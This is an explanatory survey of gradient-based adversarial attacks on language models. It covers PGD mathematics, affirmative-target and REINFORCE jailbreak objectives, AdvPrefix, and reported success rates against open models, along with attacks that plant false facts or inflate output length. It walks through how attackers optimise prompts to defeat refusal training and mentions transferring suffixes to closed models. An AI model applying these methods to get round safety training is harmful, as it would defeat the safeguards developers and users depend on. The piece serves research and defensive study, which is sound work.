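# Projected gradient attacks on language models

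## What is a projected gradient attack on a language model?

A projected gradient attack is a method for finding an input that makes a neural network more likely to produce an output the attacker has chosen. The attacker starts from some input, computes which small change would help most, and makes that change. If the result is not a permitted input, the attacker replaces it with the nearest permitted one. The attacker repeats these steps many times. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers, where the permitted inputs are pictures that look almost identical to the original. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes text as input and produces probabilities for the text that comes next.

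*Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to text prompts. Its main example was jailbreaking, which means getting a model to answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. The mathematics is the same for any target, including a harmless one such as making the word "blue" more likely.

### Tokens and probabilities

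Language models work on tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. FinBERT, a model for financial text that appears in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. Falcon 7B Instruct, one of the models that Geisler and colleagues attacked, has about 65,000.

To do arithmetic on a token, a program writes it as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for each token in the vocabulary. The token's own entry is 1 and all the others are 0. If the vocabulary were red, blue, green and sky, "blue" would be (0, 1, 0, 0). A 20-token prompt in FinBERT's vocabulary becomes a table of 610,440 numbers, of which 20 are ones.

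The model first replaces each one-hot vector with an embedding, a much shorter vector whose values it learned in training. The embeddings are the rows of a matrix, one per token, and multiplying the one-hot vector by that matrix selects that token's row. Each model has its own embeddings, so the two models in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry* represent the same token with different vectors, even though they share a vocabulary.

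At the other end, the model produces a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. These cover the next token only. A longer response comes out one token at a time, each depending on the input and on everything written so far. The probability of a whole response $y = (y_1, \ldots, y_M)$ to an input $x$ is therefore a product, which is also the starting point of *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026):

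$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{M} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose the prompt asks for the colour of a clear sky, and the tokens of the response "It is blue" have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The whole response has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. If a change to the prompt raises the last token's probability to 0.75 without changing the others, the probability of the response rises to 0.54.

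Products of probabilities become extremely small over long responses, so people add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Here the sum is −0.105 − 0.223 − 0.693 = −1.02, and $e^{-1.02}$ is 0.36, the original product. The negative of this sum is the cross-entropy, the loss that most attack papers report.

The output distribution, written $p(\cdot \mid x)$, is the set of these probabilities, one for every possible response. The attacker changes $x$ to shift this distribution.

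### Two kinds of gradient

A gradient is a list of slopes. Each entry gives the rate at which some number, such as a loss, changes when one variable moves a little and the rest stay fixed. During training, the variables are the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and the training text is fixed. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and computes how the loss changes with the input. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) leaves the weights out of its notation because they are fixed.

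Backpropagation computes the gradients used in both training and attacks. It runs the model forwards to get an output, then works back through the layers using the chain rule (the backward pass). In training, this gives a slope for every weight. An attacker continues the calculation back to the input, which may be embeddings, one-hot vectors or pixels.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put both uses in one formula, where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss, $\delta$ for the attacker's change to the input and $S$ for the changes allowed:

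$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

The outer minimisation trains a network to withstand attack, and the inner maximisation is the attack itself. Attacking a model that is already trained involves only the inner maximisation.

### The general loop

For a language model, the attacker's problem is

$$\text{maximise } J\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\big) \quad \text{over } x \in C.$$

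The objective $J$ is a single number computed from the output distribution, such as the log-probability of one fixed response. The allowed set $C$ contains the inputs the attacker may use. $C$ might be every picture within a small distance of the original for an image attack, or valid mixtures of tokens for a text attack, which must eventually be converted back into real tokens.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats one update:

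$$x_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{Proj}_C(x + a \cdot g), \qquad \mathrm{Proj}_C(u) = \arg\min_{z \in C} \lVert z - u \rVert_2$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of $J$ with respect to the input, computed at the current $x$, and $a$ is the step size. $\mathrm{Proj}_C(u)$ is the point of $C$ nearest to $u$, so a point already inside $C$ stays where it is. This is strictly gradient ascent, since it increases $J$, but most authors write the problem as minimizing a loss and call the method "descent".

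Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker may change it by at most 0.03, so it must stay between 0.47 and 0.53, and each step moves it by 0.02. If the objective rises as the pixel gets brighter, the first step takes the pixel to 0.52. The second would take it to 0.54, so the projection clips it to 0.53. Further steps leave it at 0.53 as long as the objective still rises with brightness. If changes elsewhere in the picture make the objective fall with brightness instead, the next step takes the pixel down to 0.51.

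A whole image works the same way, because when every pixel has its own interval the nearest allowed image is the one with each pixel clipped separately. Kurakin and colleagues give the exact rule for an original pixel value $X$, a proposed value $X'$ and a largest change $\epsilon$, on the usual scale from 0 to 255:

$$\mathrm{Clip}(X') = \min\{255,\; X + \epsilon,\; \max\{0,\; X - \epsilon,\; X'\}\}$$

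Limiting pixel values to between 0 and 255 keeps the result a valid picture. On the 0-to-1 scale, if the allowed change is 0.03, a pixel that starts at 0.99 can rise only to 1.00, not 1.02.

The pixel above moved by exactly 0.02 each time, however steep its slope, because the attack, like many on images, uses only the sign of each gradient entry and ignores its size. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why this does so much damage. In a linear model with $n$ inputs whose weights have average magnitude $m$, moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by $\epsilon m n$. If the average magnitude is 0.1, moving each of 1,000 inputs by 0.03 changes the output by 3.

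### Where the method came from

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a classifier give it a label they chose, while keeping every pixel in its valid range. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the attacked network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size, which is why a gradient is useful to an attacker. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, Biggio and colleagues independently discovered a gradient-based attack in the same year.

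Szegedy and colleagues used a fairly slow general-purpose optimiser. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of size $\epsilon$ along the sign of the input gradient. This method needs only one backward pass, and with $\epsilon = 0.25$ it gave a simple digit classifier an error rate of 99.9%.

Kurakin and colleagues then took many small steps and clipped after each one. They moved each pixel by one level out of 255 per step, for 20 steps when the allowed change $\epsilon$ was 16. They compared the methods on 50,000 photographs with Inception v3, an image classifier from Google. The single large step halved accuracy even at the smallest $\epsilon$ they tried, but larger values barely reduced it further until $\epsilon$ passed 32. The iterative methods fooled the classifier more often, with finer changes that left the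 picture recognisable.

Mądry and colleagues recognised that this iterated method is essentially projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard tool for optimisation under constraints, and studied how reliably it worked as an attack. They also trained networks to resist it. Under the strongest attacks in their tests, their best digit classifier kept more than 89% accuracy, and their classifier for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, kept 46%. PGD has since become a default way to test image classifiers.

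### Random starts, batches and samples

The update rule is deterministic, but most real attacks add some randomness. The oldest kind is the random restart, in which the attacker starts at a random point in the allowed set, runs the loop until the objective stops rising, and then tries again from another point. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) treats the random start as the feature that separates PGD from the earlier iterative method, but many researchers call any loop of gradient steps and projections PGD.

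An attacker can also use randomness when one input has to work in many cases. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes a single faint pattern that causes misclassification when added to most natural images. For a language model, the equivalent is one sequence of tokens that has the desired effect when appended to many different prompts. The objective is then a sum over prompts, and *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) gives a version that can also sum over several models with the same tokeniser. When there are many prompts, the attacker can compute each gradient on a small random batch, as in ordinary training, which makes the gradient noisier but requires less computation per step.

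The last source is the response itself. The attacker can compute the probability of one fixed response exactly, but an average over every response the model might produce has too many terms. With FinBERT's vocabulary, there are about $7 \times 10^{44}$ sequences of ten tokens. For an objective that uses such an average, the attacker has to sample responses and estimate the gradient from them.

### What projection guarantees

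Projection guarantees that the input is allowed after every update, however noisy the gradient and however large the step, but not that the input scores well on the objective. The objective of a deep network has many peaks, and following the gradient leads to one that may not be the highest. A step that is too large can even lower the objective, so implementations often record the best input found so far. Geisler and colleagues return that input at the end.

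For some simple models, the gradient does find the true optimum. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, a single sign step gives the most damaging input in the whole box. No such result is known for deep networks, and Kurakin and colleagues warn that none of their methods is certain to produce a misclassification.

The best reason to trust PGD on images is an experiment in which Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points on each of five pictures from each of their two datasets. For each picture, the final losses were tightly bunched, with no extreme outliers. Yet the end points lay about as far apart as random points in the box, so the runs had found different peaks of similar height. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher peaks, but acknowledged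 that a much higher, isolated one could exist that their runs had missed. The experiment used small image classifiers, so it doesn't establish that the peaks of a language model's objective are also similar in height.

### What the attacker needs

To compute $g$, the attacker needs the model's architecture, its weights, and enough computing power and memory for a backward pass. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) defines a white-box attack as one where the attacker has complete knowledge of the model's architecture, weights and gradients.

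NIST's general definition of a white-box attack requires the attacker to know the training data as well as the model's architecture and parameters. Taken literally, this would make an attack on a downloadable model with secret training data a "gray-box" attack. But NIST's discussion of white-box attacks on classifiers requires only knowledge of the architecture and parameters. That requirement makes more sense here because the PGD loop doesn't use the training data.

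Anyone can meet these conditions for a model whose weights are public. Geisler and colleagues ran each of their experiments on a single graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory, against models of about seven billion parameters. The developer of a closed model can also meet them for that model. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* reduces the computation spent on the backward pass by training a predictor that estimates the gradient from the model's intermediate activations. This doesn't help outsiders attack a closed model, because they can't access its activations either.

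A text-only interface to a closed model provides none of this. The user can submit only real tokens, so they cannot make the small changes to the prompt that the update requires. The interface also returns sampled replies rather than probabilities, so if a change to the prompt raised the chance of "blue" from 0.50 to 0.51, the attacker would need thousands of replies to notice.

Some interfaces do reveal logits or probabilities, and the literature disagrees about what to call attacks that use them. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) classifies them as white-box attacks, while NIST classifies score-based attacks as black-box. An attacker can use scores to estimate an image classifier's gradient by comparing its outputs for slightly different pictures. On text, the attacker can still only swap whole tokens. One method that Yi and colleagues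 describe changes a few tokens at random and keeps the change if the target token becomes more likely. This trial-and-error search can work well, but it doesn't use a gradient.

Geisler and colleagues did not test their attack on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and they state that it does not apply to them directly. An outsider can still run PGD on an open model, using only the open model's gradients, and paste the resulting text into a closed one.

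## What does the attacker maximise when one response is fixed as the target?

The simplest objective is $J(x) = \log p(y^* \mid x)$, the log-probability of a single response $y^*$ that the attacker writes in advance. It is the sum of the target's token log-probabilities, which is the negative of the cross-entropy. Suppose the prompt asks for the colour of the sky and the target is "Pale blue". If the model gives "Pale" a probability of 0.2 and then gives "blue" 0.5, the target has probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Its cross-entropy is 1.61 + 0.69 = 2.30 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Because the attacker already knows every token of the target, a single forward pass over the prompt and target gives all of these probabilities without generating any text.

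The slope of $\log p$ is $1/p$, so the least likely tokens have the most influence on the gradient. Raising "Pale" from 0.20 to 0.21 lowers the loss by 0.049 nats, while raising "blue" from 0.50 to 0.51 lowers it by 0.020.

Some researchers sum the loss over the target's tokens, as in *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026), and others average it. With one target, the best input is the same either way, but when the objective combines several targets, summing gives longer ones more weight.

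### The first token

The standard loss is 2.30 nats whether "Pale" and "blue" have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5 or 0.5 and 0.2, but the model can respond quite differently to the two inputs. Many evaluations use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. If another token is more likely than "Pale" at the start, the response misses the target however likely "blue" would have been. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) therefore adds a large penalty as soon as the greedy response departs from the target. This penalty changes in a jump rather than gradually, so it suits that paper's random search better than a gradient attack.

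A margin loss is easier to combine with gradients. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) adapts one that Carlini and Wagner designed for image classifiers. The loss pushes the target token's logit above the highest logit among all the other tokens by a set margin. If "Pale" has a logit of 4.0, the highest other logit is 4.5 and the margin is 1, the attacker still has to raise "Pale" by 1.5 relative to that other token. With the margin, the target token can lose some of its lead and still have the highest logit after the attacker converts a relaxed input back into real tokens.

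### How far the effect reaches

In *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026) used cross-entropy to make a model repeat false facts planted in a passage, rather than to overcome refusals. They kept only passages where the model still gave the answer it had learned in training, despite a planted claim such as that the BBC develops macOS. They then searched for 20 tokens to add to the end of each passage, using greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method that swaps real tokens one at a time. The target was the planted answer followed by a full stop and the marker that ends the model's turn. On one set of passages, the added tokens made Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, give the planted answer 97.8% of the time.

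The effect did not spread far beyond the target. When Ho and colleagues asked a model with the optimised passage which country the developer of macOS is based in, it declined to answer. They had to add several such questions to the objective before the planted fact carried over to follow-ups not used in the search.

### Moving away from the original answer

An attacker who only wants to change the output doesn't need a target and can, for example, maximise the cross-entropy of the model's original answer. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) describes such an attack on GPT-2. The attack picks token positions at random, uses gradients to shortlist replacements, and tests the shortlist directly. As a control, the paper compares each accepted swap with a random token in the same position, which separates the effect of the gradient from the effect of editing the text. *LAMP* (2026) applies the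 same idea to models that take several images as input, using small, bounded pixel changes to lower the probability of the correct token.

Another option is to push the whole output distribution away from the clean one. *Target-driven Attack for Large Language Models* (2024) measures the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If $P$ is the clean distribution and $Q$ the attacked one, this is

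$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

Suppose the next token can only be "blue", "grey" or "green", with clean probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and an attack changes them to (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). The divergence is

$$0.7 \log\tfrac{0.7}{0.2} + 0.2 \log\tfrac{0.2}{0.7} + 0.1 \log\tfrac{0.1}{0.1} = 0.877 - 0.251 + 0 \approx 0.63 \text{ nats.}$$

Changing the probabilities to (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) would give 0.82 nats, so an attacker who maximises divergence would prefer to raise the probability of "green" rather than "grey". The objective rewards any large change in the probabilities, whether or not the new answer is sensible.

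The divergence has its minimum, zero, when the attacked input equals the clean input, so the gradient there is also zero. The attacker therefore has to begin from a slightly different input, for example by using a random start.

*Goal-guided Generative Prompt Injection Attack on Large Language Models* (2024) avoids computing the divergence by assuming that the outputs for the clean and attacked texts follow Gaussian distributions centred on the two inputs, with the same covariance. The divergence then reduces to half the squared distance between the inputs, scaled by that covariance, so the attacker can look for a text far from the clean one. The algebra is correct, but a language model outputs probabilities over discrete tokens, and there is little reason to expect these to behave like a Gaussian centred on the prompt.

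*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) proposes an objective that uses neither a target nor a clean output for comparison. The attack maximises the entropy of the first token, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability, so that repeated sampling produces a wide variety of responses. Changing the distribution from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) leaves the entropy at 0.80 nats, so this objective would not reward the change, even though the KL divergence between the two distributions is large.

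For a classifier with two labels, making one label less likely makes the other more likely, so targeted and untargeted attacks are nearly equivalent. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), which is about attacks on training data, points out that this isn't true for text. Nearly all of a language model's possible responses are useless to an attacker who wants a specific one, so making the original response less likely hardly helps.

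### Making outputs longer

In *Chatter Attack*, Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) try to make models write as much as possible, which costs the operator money and slows the service for other users. Some earlier attacks used a long target, such as a greeting repeated 24 times. Others lowered the logit of the token that ends a response. Miao and colleagues argue that both are hard to optimise, because a single unexpected token can make a long response diverge from what the attacker intended.

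Their own target is a short opening that expresses doubt, meant to make the model second-guess itself. They wanted an opening that the model might plausibly produce anyway, so they compared candidates by perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token. On a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, an opening about needing to add a twist had a perplexity of 82 (4.4 nats per token), against 331 (5.8 nats per token) for one about how much cats sleep.

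The opening alone did not always produce a long response. In failed attempts, tokens late in the response had low attention weights on the opening. Miao and colleagues therefore added one term to the objective that raises those weights and another that raises the entropy of each generated token. With all three terms, responses to a set of school maths problems became up to 31.5 times as long.

### The affirmative target

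In jailbreaking, the attacker usually can't write out the full answer, since getting it is the point of the attack. Most attacks use an affirmative target instead, typically "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. If a developer had trained a model to refuse cooking questions, the target might be "Sure, here is a recipe for pancakes". The probability of an opening $o$ is the total probability of every response that begins with it:

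$$p(o \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(o, c \mid x)$$

Here $c$ runs over all possible continuations, so the opening is a much easier target than any one complete recipe. The attacker is betting that most of the probability will go to continuations that contain a recipe.

The bet is reasonable because a language model predicts each token from the text so far, including its own output. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, showed how much the opening of a response can matter, even in models with no safety training. The base version of Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions. When the researchers forced each response to begin "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma 7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

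Qi and colleagues also tested the reverse, starting the responses of the safety-trained versions of these models with the first few tokens of a harmful answer. As they supplied more tokens, the share of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50%. They then compared the base and safety-trained models' output distributions at each token of harmful answers. The KL divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than later on, which showed that safety training had mostly changed how responses begin.

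Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, attribute this to models' tendency to continue a response the way it started. They measured the probability two base models assigned to each token of 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. In both cases it rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off. If a base model already continues a refusal well, training it on whole refusals produces small gradients at the later tokens, so the model learns mostly from the opening. But they also found that a short harmful passage inserted well into a refusal can turn the rest of the response harmful, so an opening makes some continuations more likely without determining them.

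### Where the affirmative target fails

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, used GCG to find a suffix that gave the affirmative target a probability of more than 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B. This was close to ideal by the standard loss, but the model produced the target opening and then completed the response harmlessly.

They describe the affirmative target as an inconsistent objective. The term comes from work by Tramèr and colleagues on testing defences, which asks for loss functions where "higher loss values result in strictly stronger attacks" (they write the attack as maximising a loss). In other words, whenever one input scores better than another on the objective, it should also be more likely to get the behaviour the attacker wants. That likelihood splits into two parts:

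$$p(\text{success} \mid x) = p(o \mid x)\, p(\text{success} \mid x, o) + p(\text{not } o \mid x)\, p(\text{success} \mid x, \text{not } o)$$

The affirmative objective maximises only $p(o \mid x)$. Suppose one suffix makes the pancake opening 60% likely, but a recipe follows that opening only 5% of the time. Another suffix makes the opening 20% likely, and a recipe follows it half the time. If the model never gives a recipe without the opening, the first suffix succeeds 3% of the time and the second 10%, but the first has the lower loss, 0.51 nats against 1.61.

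Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, found the same pattern across many attacks. They ran GCG with the usual target on four open models, using 50 harmful requests, and labelled 800 responses by hand. About 90% of the attacks on each model failed. Attacks that reached a lower loss got fewer outright refusals, but more responses that stopped after the opening or were off-topic, vague or sarcastic. The failure rate stayed above 80% however low the loss went.

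Zhu and colleagues then wrote the opening into the response themselves, which is equivalent to reducing the loss to zero. The refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher. This is the strongest evidence against the target, because it rules out a weak optimiser as the explanation for the remaining failures.

This is compatible with the results of Qi and colleagues, who got harmful responses more than half the time by supplying the start of an answer. They supplied tokens from real harmful answers, while Zhu and colleagues supplied only the stock opening and counted incomplete and sarcastic responses as failures. A joke about pancakes follows from "Sure, here is a recipe for pancakes" about as naturally as a recipe does. Ho and colleagues had a similar problem in a harmless setting. Models often named the planted answer and then rejected it, so the researchers had to judge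 each response in full.

*TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the affirmative target but penalises what tends to follow it. The attack first collects some of the model's refusals and lowers the probability of each one coming after the target. Once the model produces something close to the target, the attack penalises whatever continuation the model currently gives, to push it towards a different one. It succeeded on every request for three open models, compared with 54% to 98% for GCG. However, an earlier variant of GCG also reached 100% on all three, and TAO-Attack changes both the loss and how the search picks tokens, so these figures don't show how much the penalties contribute.

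### Choosing an opening that suits the model

It can also be hard to make a model produce the stock opening. Zhu and colleagues noticed that Llama 3 rarely begins a response with "Sure" but often begins with "Here". Replacing "Sure, here" with "Here" in the target lowered the loss and made attacks succeed more often.

The AdvPrefix method automates the choice of target opening. Language models without refusal training write many candidate openings for each request, and the attacker scores each candidate in two ways. The first score is how often the attacked model goes on to give a complete, faithful answer when the attacker supplies the opening. This estimates the factor $p(\text{success} \mid x, o)$, which the standard objective ignores. The second score is the opening's cross-entropy before any optimisation, which indicates how hard the opening will be to produce. The two scores often conflict,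 since longer openings tend to commit the model more firmly to answering but are less likely, so AdvPrefix ranks candidates by a weighted sum of both.

The attacker can also target several openings at once by maximising the logarithm of their total probability, $\log \sum_o p(o \mid x)$. If one opening has probability 0.5 and another almost zero, the total is still about 0.5, but the sum of their log-probabilities would be very low because of the unlikely opening.

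The table gives success rates for GCG on Llama 3 8B with the standard target and with a single AdvPrefix opening.

| Test | Standard target | AdvPrefix |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, 20-token suffix | 12.8% | 54.6% |
| Zhu and colleagues, 40-token suffix | 16.4% | 69.7% |
| Zhu and colleagues, whole 40-token prompt | 14.1% | 79.5% |
| Geisler and colleagues, 20-token suffix | 35% | 70% |
| Geisler and colleagues, same, with circuit breakers | 2% | 14% |

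The two groups' figures are not directly comparable. Geisler and colleagues used 200 requests from the HarmBench benchmark and its judge, which Zhu and colleagues found too generous to incomplete and sarcastic responses. Zhu and colleagues used 50 requests and their own stricter judge, but that judge had also helped to choose the openings, so it is useful that another group saw a large gain with a different judge. A better opening helped much less in the last row, where the model had circuit breakers, extra training meant to break off harmful answers partway.

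Generating the openings for AdvPrefix also took Geisler and colleagues about five minutes per request on two high-end graphics processors. The openings then stay fixed during the attack, even though the model's output distribution shifts as the input changes. In *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead choose a new target every round. They sample responses to the current prompt, pick the one that best meets criteria such as harmfulness and relevance, and minimise its cross-entropy for several steps before sampling again. They report a 100% success rate on 40 open models, while the best earlier attacks averaged 53.2% on the four models used for comparison. The scorer that judged success used much the same criteria as the one that picked the targets, which probably favoured their method.

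## How can an attack target the whole distribution of responses?

A fixed target covers only one of the many responses that would suit the attacker. A model that normally refuses cooking questions might give a pancake recipe that opens with a list of ingredients, a greeting or a warning about hot oil, and an attacker who wants the recipe has no reason to care which. In their 2025 paper, Geisler and colleagues therefore replaced the target with a score. A judge, usually another language model, gives each response $y$ a reward $R(y)$ between 0 and 1. The attacker maximises the average reward over all the responses the model might give:

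$$J(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}[R(y)] = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, R(y)$$

Suppose the model refuses 90% of the time, tells a joke about pancakes 8% of the time and gives a recipe 2% of the time. If the judge's rewards for these responses are 0, 0.1 and 1, the expected reward is 0.08 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.028.

The number has a simple meaning if the judge is calibrated, which means that its rewards match real frequencies. One in ten of the jokes would then contain a usable recipe. The reward equals the probability that a given response shows the behaviour, so

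$$J(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, P(\text{behaviour} \mid y) = P(\text{behaviour} \mid x).$$

In the example, the attacker gets a recipe 2.8% of the time. Any input with a higher $J$ is more likely to produce the behaviour, a consistency that the affirmative target lacks.

This approach assumes that the judge is calibrated. Geisler and colleagues used judges from HarmBench, which output "yes" or "no" to classify whether a response shows the behaviour. The reward is $p_{\text{yes}} / (p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{other}})$, where $p_{\text{other}}$ is the probability of the judge's most likely token other than "yes". If the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.3, the reward is 0.67. Nearly all rewards were close to 0 or 1 in practice.

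### A gradient from sampled responses

The attacker has to estimate the expected reward from samples. But a sampled response is a list of whole tokens, and it doesn't change smoothly when the input does. REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, avoids the problem by differentiating the probabilities instead of the responses:

$$\nabla_x J = \sum_y R(y)\, \nabla_x p(y \mid x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, R(y)\, \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(y)\, \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x)\big]$$

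The middle step holds because the slope of $\log p$ is the slope of $p$ divided by $p$. The last expression is an average over the model's responses, so the attacker can estimate it by sampling a few responses, scoring each one and averaging the resulting terms. Each $\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x)$ is the gradient from an ordinary fixed-target attack with $y$ as the target. The attacker needs only the judge's score, not a gradient through the judge.

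Developers usually apply this identity to a model's weights, as *iGRPO* (2026) does to train models to reason. Geisler and colleagues keep the weights fixed and differentiate with respect to the prompt's one-hot vectors. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) points out that when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, plain REINFORCE maximises the probability of a correct answer. This is the same result as above, for a judge that is always certain and right.

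A small example illustrates the identity. Suppose the response is either "blue", with probability 0.2, or "grey", and one input variable raises the logit of "blue" one for one. The slope of the probability of "blue" is then 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The slope of $\log p$ is 0.8 for "blue" and −0.2 for "grey". With a reward of 1 for "blue" and 0 for "grey", the REINFORCE average is 0.2 × 1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0 × (−0.2) = 0.16, which matches the slope computed directly.

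### Subtracting a baseline

The average is right, but single samples are noisy. In the example, 80% of samples are "grey" and contribute nothing, while the other 20% are "blue" and contribute 0.8 each. Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from every reward reduces the noise. With a baseline of 0.5, each "blue" contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and each "grey" contributes (−0.5) × (−0.2) = 0.1. The average is still 0.16, but the standard deviation falls from 0.32 to 0.12.

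The baseline leaves the average unchanged because the probabilities always sum to one, so the average of $\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x)$ is zero. As *iGRPO* notes, this requires a baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled tokens it is paired with. The leave-one-out baseline, which Kool, van Hoof and Welling proposed in 2019, meets the condition by giving each response the mean reward of the others. For $K$ independent samples with rewards $R_1, \ldots, R_K$, the weight on response $i$ is

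$$w_i = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \neq i} R_j.$$

Suppose four responses have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. For the successful response, the mean reward of the other three is 0, so its weight is 1 − 0 = 1. For each failure, that mean is 1/3, so its weight is 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. The update makes the successful response more likely and the three failures less likely.

If all four rewards are equal, every weight is zero and the attacker learns nothing. Geisler and colleagues therefore add an imaginary fifth response with a reward of 0.1. When all four responses fail, each has a weight of −0.025, so the update moves away from all of them. When all four earn a reward of 1, each has a weight of 0.225. In the example with one success, the weights become 0.975 and −0.275.

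### Which responses the attack uses

Early in an attack, successes are rare. If the model gives a recipe 2% of the time, four random samples contain no recipe 92% of the time. Geisler and colleagues therefore choose most of their responses deliberately. They use up to four at each step:

- The seed is a response that the attacker supplies, by default the affirmative target. The attack sets the reward for this text to at least 0.5, whatever the judge's score, and lets the model continue it up to 128 tokens.
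- The random response is a sample at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that favours likely tokens more than the model's own probabilities do.
- The greedy response takes the most likely token at every position.
- The best response so far joins the set once some response in the run has scored above 0.2. Above 0.75, the attack starts to prefer responses that are longer or easier for the model to produce.

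The REINFORCE identity requires samples drawn in proportion to their probability. Only the random response comes close to that, so the estimate is biased and doesn't point along the gradient of $J$, even on average. The attacker could correct much of the bias by reweighting each response according to how likely the model was to produce it, but Geisler and colleagues left the estimate uncorrected because it worked well. They also acknowledge that their practical loss isn't strictly consistent, partly because the baseline changes from step to step. The attack therefore optimises an approximation to the probability of the behaviour.

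The affirmative attack is the extreme case of this bias. If the attacker uses only the seed, gives it a reward of 1 and drops the baseline, the estimate reduces to $\nabla_x \log p(\text{seed} \mid x)$, the ordinary gradient for a fixed target.

Geisler and colleagues added the responses one at a time to a GCG attack on Llama 3 8B. The seed alone succeeded on 35% of requests, or on 36% when the model extended it to 128 tokens. Adding the random response gave 34%. Then adding the best response so far raised the rate to 56%, and adding the greedy response raised it to 73%. The random response made no measurable difference by itself, but it can be the first to succeed, and the attack then keeps it as the best so far. In one plotted run, a random response succeeded at step 7 and the greedy response at step 17. The seed became more likely at first, then less likely once the greedy response had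 succeeded, so the attack had switched to a different answer.

They also weighted the tokens within each response, so that the first counts five times as much as the 128th. If two responses share an opening, the shared tokens get the higher of the two rewards. Without this rule, a recipe and a joke that both began with "Here is" would push the probability of "Here is" in opposite directions.

### What the new objective achieved

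Geisler and colleagues ran PGD and GCG on HarmBench's 200 standard requests, first with the affirmative target and then with REINFORCE, and kept the attacks' other settings the same. The table gives the share of requests for which HarmBench's main judge counted the greedy response as a success.

| Model | PGD, affirmative | PGD, REINFORCE | GCG, affirmative | GCG, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
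| Gemma 1.1 2B | 56% | 82% | 57% | 88% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 54% | 84% | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B | 17% | 22% | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57% | 69% | 35% | 73% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 87% | 94% | 86% | 95% |

The rate rose in every case, but PGD's increase on Llama 2 7B was only ten requests out of 200 in a single run, which could be chance. GCG gained 24 points on the same model, so the objective can work there.

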